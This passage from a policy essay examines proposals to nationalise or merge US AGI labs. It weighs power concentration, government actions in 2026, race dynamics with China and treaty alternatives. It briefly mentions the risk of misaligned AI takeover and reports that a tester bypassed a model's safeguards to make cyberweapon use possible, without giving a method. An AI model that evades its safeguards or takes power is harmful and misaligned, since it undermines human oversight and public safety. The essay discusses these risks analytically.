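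So security justifies heavy government involvement, but it justifies a merger only if the government can protect one site well enough but not three. Davidson and Hadshar list this possibility among the ways they could be wrong, and say they are not security experts. They might also be wrong that regulation can restrain racing between Western labs, or that China would speed up in response to a merger. Somebody might design a single project that really limits its own power. Having several projects might also work out badly in practice, since both arrangements need a competent government.

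Their verdict also depends on how they weigh the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI against the risk of dictatorship. They put the chance of such a takeover below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and they have not modelled the trade-off. A commenter objected that the whole case rests on this estimate, because it hardly matters which humans hold power if the AI takes it from them. One author replied that a higher estimate would still not settle the question, since merging the projects might intensify the race with China and so make an AI takeover more likely.

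### Could a single project have limited power?

Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no plan robust enough to stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it has enormous power. Competitors restrain a company whether or not it wants them to, but a government project's rules are policy, which the government can change.

One of their own ideas is to give the project a narrow remit. In the version in the LessWrong comments, it would only pre-train models and test them for catastrophic dangers. More than five private companies would adapt and sell the models. The project could not lobby, advertise or charge monopoly prices, and it would be closely monitored. But it would still be allowed to make the AI research agents it needs for its work, and those are the systems that drive an intelligence explosion. The remit limits what the project may do with its power, and a leader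 who controlled both the project and its monitors could widen the remit.

The requirement to share models with competing sellers gives outsiders some power of their own, but how much depends on whether they receive the weights. If they can only use models on the project's computers, the project can quickly cut them off. If they have the weights, the project cannot easily take them back, but it can withhold the next model, and the old one will soon be obsolete. Each company that holds the weights is also another place they could be stolen from, which weakens the security case for merging.

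In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority under an act of Congress. The project would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before training it, using it internally or giving it new permissions. She draws on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Senate must confirm that board's members, and no more than three can belong to one party. It can only make recommendations, whereas her board could forbid a training run. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

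This gives people inside the project the power to stop it, which is an advantage over a written rule alone. But the board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to the government. A perfectly obedient model would pass the board's tests even if a president meant to use it for a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse puts power concentration outside the scope of her proposal, though she wants a plan for responding to a coup by people within the project, possibly with emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Such a plan might work against a rogue director, but not against a president.

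Other governments might be harder to dismiss. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It would have nine founding members, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Major ones, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be unlocked only if two-thirds of the founders acted together.

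These physical obstacles, which the purely domestic designs mostly lack, would make it harder for an American president to take over but might not prevent it. MacAskill includes the split weights only "if technically feasible", and American forces could seize the data centres on American soil and try to disable the switches. The members would also ban frontier training outside the project, so it would still be a monopoly, without the competition that Intelsat faced from other satellite systems and later from fibre-optic cables. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* gives that competition as one reason Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

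MacAskill tentatively favours the plan, but he worries about bureaucracy and power concentration and does not intend to pursue the work further. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which he wrote with Hadshar, considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. They argue that a coalition of democracies would then be better than either a company or a single state, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. They do not claim that this argument is decisive once other considerations are taken into account.

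The allies would have some leverage at first. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips, and MacAskill suggests they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from an American project that excluded them. They would have to use that leverage before the project could make the equipment itself.

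## Is a national project inevitable, and would it intensify the race with China?

Aschenbrenner expects a national project because he thinks no government would leave a decisive weapon to start-ups. In 2024 a critic on the EA Forum accepted his forecasts of investment and progress, and agreed that AI would be essential to military power, but saw no reason why the state would have to run the industry. Electricity, steel, explosives and computers are also essential to military power, yet governments mostly buy them from private companies and are often not the largest customer.

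States can do this because the secrets are in the last few steps of production. A foreign power that understands electricity and jet engines may still be unable to build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception. The critic thought AI models would be more like electricity, because an army would have to add software, equipment and secret knowledge before it could do much with them. That was a fair description in 2024. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, while a product that wrapped a model in software for planning and using tools solved 14% to 23%.

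Models now need much less help. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, could carry out cyberattacks at the level of elite state hackers, so anyone who stole its weights would have most of what a cyberweapon requires. This weakens the comparison with electricity, but a state can control a dangerous product without owning it. American companies, for example, own nuclear power stations and run them under federal licence.

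Two other critics expected something like this for AI and called it "soft nationalisation". The government would gradually tighten its control as its security worries grew. It might station inspectors in the labs, restrict whom they could sell to or require advance approval for large training runs. It might even choose their directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It would take full ownership only as a last resort, because several of the labs belong to companies worth over a trillion dollars and officials credit private competition for America's lead. These obstacles count against compulsory purchase more than against The Project, which would leave the shares in private hands. Whether the labs would merge remains in dispute.

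Forethought's paper on a single Western project points out that defence contracts and partnerships can give a government a large role without a merger. Rising costs need not force a merger either, as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. Suppose each company must spend $500 billion to develop AGI, and the total revenue is $1.2 trillion. Two companies that split the revenue would get $600 billion each and make a profit. A third would cut each share to $400 billion, and all three would lose money. If the total revenue were only $900 billion, only one company could develop AGI at a profit.

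This calculation assumes that the companies share the market equally and that competition does not lower prices. But a company six months ahead might take nearly all the revenue, so the calculation shows only that high costs do not guarantee a monopoly. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a monopoly, though Congress could exempt a national project.

### Government control of the labs since 2024

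Aschenbrenner expected officials to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but they started earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" in its 2024 report. President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 used similar language, but according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), the order put the Department of Energy's laboratories to work on science with AI and left the private labs separate. By April 2026, several senators had proposed that federal agencies study "potential nationalization". Gibbons (2026) criticizes the comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy in the wrong direction.

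The first serious confrontation between the government and an AI lab was over a contract. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic would not let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that he reportedly thought would let him take the technology on the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February 2026 the administration instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from government contracts. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day. Because there were several labs, one could refuse the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could quickly turn to another.

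In June the government turned from contracts to the release of new models. Trump had been about to sign an order on early government access to them, but the White House cancelled the ceremony because technology leaders objected. According to Lawfare, the loudest complaint was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, and some also feared that voluntary review would become licensing. Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the order's assurance that it authorised no mandatory licensing.

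On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He thinks the government probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

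The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyberweapon usable. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The models returned on 1 July.

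OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It said this should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). A wider launch had to wait for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls it a de facto licensing regime.

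The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could obstruct the coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner wants. Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, which a president could do even if every lab remained private and separate.

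So far, soft nationalisation describes these events better than The Project does. By mid-2026 the government could delay a release or have a model shut off within hours, but Dubach finds no merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no democratic coalition. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, because its window runs to 2028 and he expected Washington to hesitate for a long time before acting suddenly.

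The June letter took effect the same day, which complicates Aschenbrenner's claim that regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion. But the letter only controlled who could use the models. An order like that would not stop a lab's American staff from using its AI to build better AI, and it would not protect the weights from spies.

### Other reasons to nationalise

Some people now want nationalisation for different reasons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) suggests that public ownership could align the models with democratic values rather than profit. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Some readers took this as a proposal to rescue the companies, so Ackerman explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that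 he meant expropriation.

Either proposal could lead to a publicly owned AI company without an intelligence explosion or a race with China. Ackerman also worries that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation could embed it further, unless Congress gave the companies to a body that the president and the Pentagon did not control.

Adam Thierer argues against public ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that calls for central control follow every major technological revolution. The R Street Institute argues that if the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow, and markets would stagnate. Stagnation is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner than for Ackerman, because The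 Project has to stay ahead of China, while somebody who mainly fears the companies might be happy to see them slow down.

### Does the forecast help to bring about the race?

Another critic on the EA Forum argued in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the situation he claimed to describe. The argument relies on the theory of securitisation, which holds that calling something a threat to survival gets it treated as one only if the speaker has authority and the audience agrees. The number of deaths does not determine whether people treat something as such a threat. A missile that kills five people might well lead to war, but nobody expects their government to bomb a power station just across the border because its smoke kills ten people a year.

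Treating AGI as a matter of national survival also makes China the threat and secrecy, speed and military superiority the natural response, whereas treating it as a matter of human survival makes the technology itself the threat and gives rivals a reason to restrain it together. The critic counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Situational Awareness and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words, and the critic feared that once officials adopted his view, they would dismiss a pause too.

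In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to make the great powers treat something as a threat to all humanity, including nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that when the attempts failed, the great powers had usually put national security before humanity. Four of the ten at least partly succeeded, so great powers can sometimes restrain themselves.

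These cases cannot show that the framing caused the failures. The United States and the Soviet Union were already becoming rivals when they discussed international control of atomic energy, and their rivalry could explain both the nationalist language and the lack of agreement. There are also only ten cases, and they differ in important ways. Industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer fairly cheaply, whereas nobody has a cheap substitute for superintelligence. The successes were mixed, too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme. One of the ten cases is AI itself, and its outcome is still unknown.

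The critic's more specific point about leads is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner's plan to use some of the lead for safety work requires officials to recognise that they are ahead, but security establishments often believe they are in a close race when they are not. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. A government that fears China enough to merge its labs would later have to be calm enough to stop for six months while China catches up. The AI Now Institute describes how arms-race reasoning makes any restraint on AI companies seem unpatriotic, and technology leaders used much the same reasoning against the June order.

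Still, an essay may have less influence than the critic feared. The June order followed Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do, which would have alarmed the Pentagon even if nobody had written Situational Awareness. Washington also has not consistently treated AI as a struggle for survival, as Aschenbrenner does. Dubach notes that in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful AI chips to China in return for a 25% payment to the government.

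### Would a merger increase the American lead?

Pooling the labs' chips should speed up American progress, but whether the lead over China really grew would depend on China's response. Suppose that separate American labs would reach superintelligence in 36 months and China in 48, and that a merger would save the Americans six months:

| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |
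| Merger, no Chinese response | 30 months | 48 months | 18 months |
| Merger, and China also saves six months | 30 months | 42 months | 12 months |
| The same, but bureaucracy costs the US three months | 33 months | 42 months | 9 months |

If China also saves six months, the American lead does not grow, and everyone has six months less to prepare. If the merged project is slower than hoped, a six-month pause leaves it only three months ahead. The numbers are invented, but Forethought considers each of these effects plausible and thinks that, on balance, a merger would probably intensify the race. Forethought could be wrong if China has too few chips to speed up, or if the American merger goes unusually well. China might also respond to the size of American data centres whoever owns them, in which case avoiding a merger would not prevent that response.

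Critics of centralisation argue that it might slow the United States down by adding bureaucracy and losing the ideas that come from several teams trying different approaches. China could also interfere. Forethought suggests that it might blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* adds that a project built with parts from existing supply chains could bring Chinese sabotage devices into its data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

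The race could also lead to war before anyone wins it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* calls this part of the "Manhattan Trap". If Chinese leaders believe Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, they have a strong reason to attack The Project before it succeeds, and American leaders would have the same reason to attack a Chinese project. An attack would still be extremely dangerous, and fear of retaliation might prevent it, but the temptation to strike first grows as the case for racing becomes more convincing.

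### A treaty now or an offer later

The obvious alternative is an agreement not to race. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that once both governments understand superintelligence well enough to fear it, they will also understand that falling a few months behind could mean never catching up. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and start an intelligence explosion, and each would expect the other to do the same. He points to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thinks address a much easier problem.

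Aschenbrenner prefers that a coalition of democracies win a secure lead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else. Situational Awareness compares this to how the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons, by offering help with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs and backing the arrangement with military force. He made this case in June 2024, before the criticisms described here, so it is not a direct reply to them.

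His worry about cheating is reasonable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control partly because the United States would obey the rules and China would not. Verification would be difficult because satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to design medicines or train a stronger model. A government would have to let foreign inspectors examine how its chips were being used, and better algorithms might later allow it to cheat with fewer chips. China would have similar doubts about the United States, particularly if American researchers had moved to a secret site to work on The Project.

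The critic who wrote about securitisation thought an agreement might still be possible because neither the United States nor China has superintelligence yet. If each fears losing the race, and both want to keep their nuclear deterrents, both could gain by stopping. The critic contrasted this with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not be the first to give up its own bomb programme.

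The Baruch Plan is an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner as well. The United States made the offer when it had a secure lead and the Soviet Union had no bomb, and the Soviet Union refused and built its own. The later nuclear bargain persuaded many smaller countries not to build bombs, but the Soviet Union and China both had them by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. A further difficulty, according to Dubach, is that bombs need rare materials that states can guard, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them indefinitely.

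Chinese leaders would also have to believe the promise to share the benefits. They would be giving up their own superintelligence in exchange for medicines, technology and wealth from a country that could soon disable their nuclear weapons. If the United States later stopped sharing, they could do little about it. They might also notice that Aschenbrenner wants the free world to "prevail" over them. The offer would be more credible if it included something China could keep even if relations broke down, such as its own data centres and a copy of the model weights, but providing these would reduce the lead that was supposed to make the offer possible. As the United States waits, its position grows stronger and China has less reason to trust its promises.
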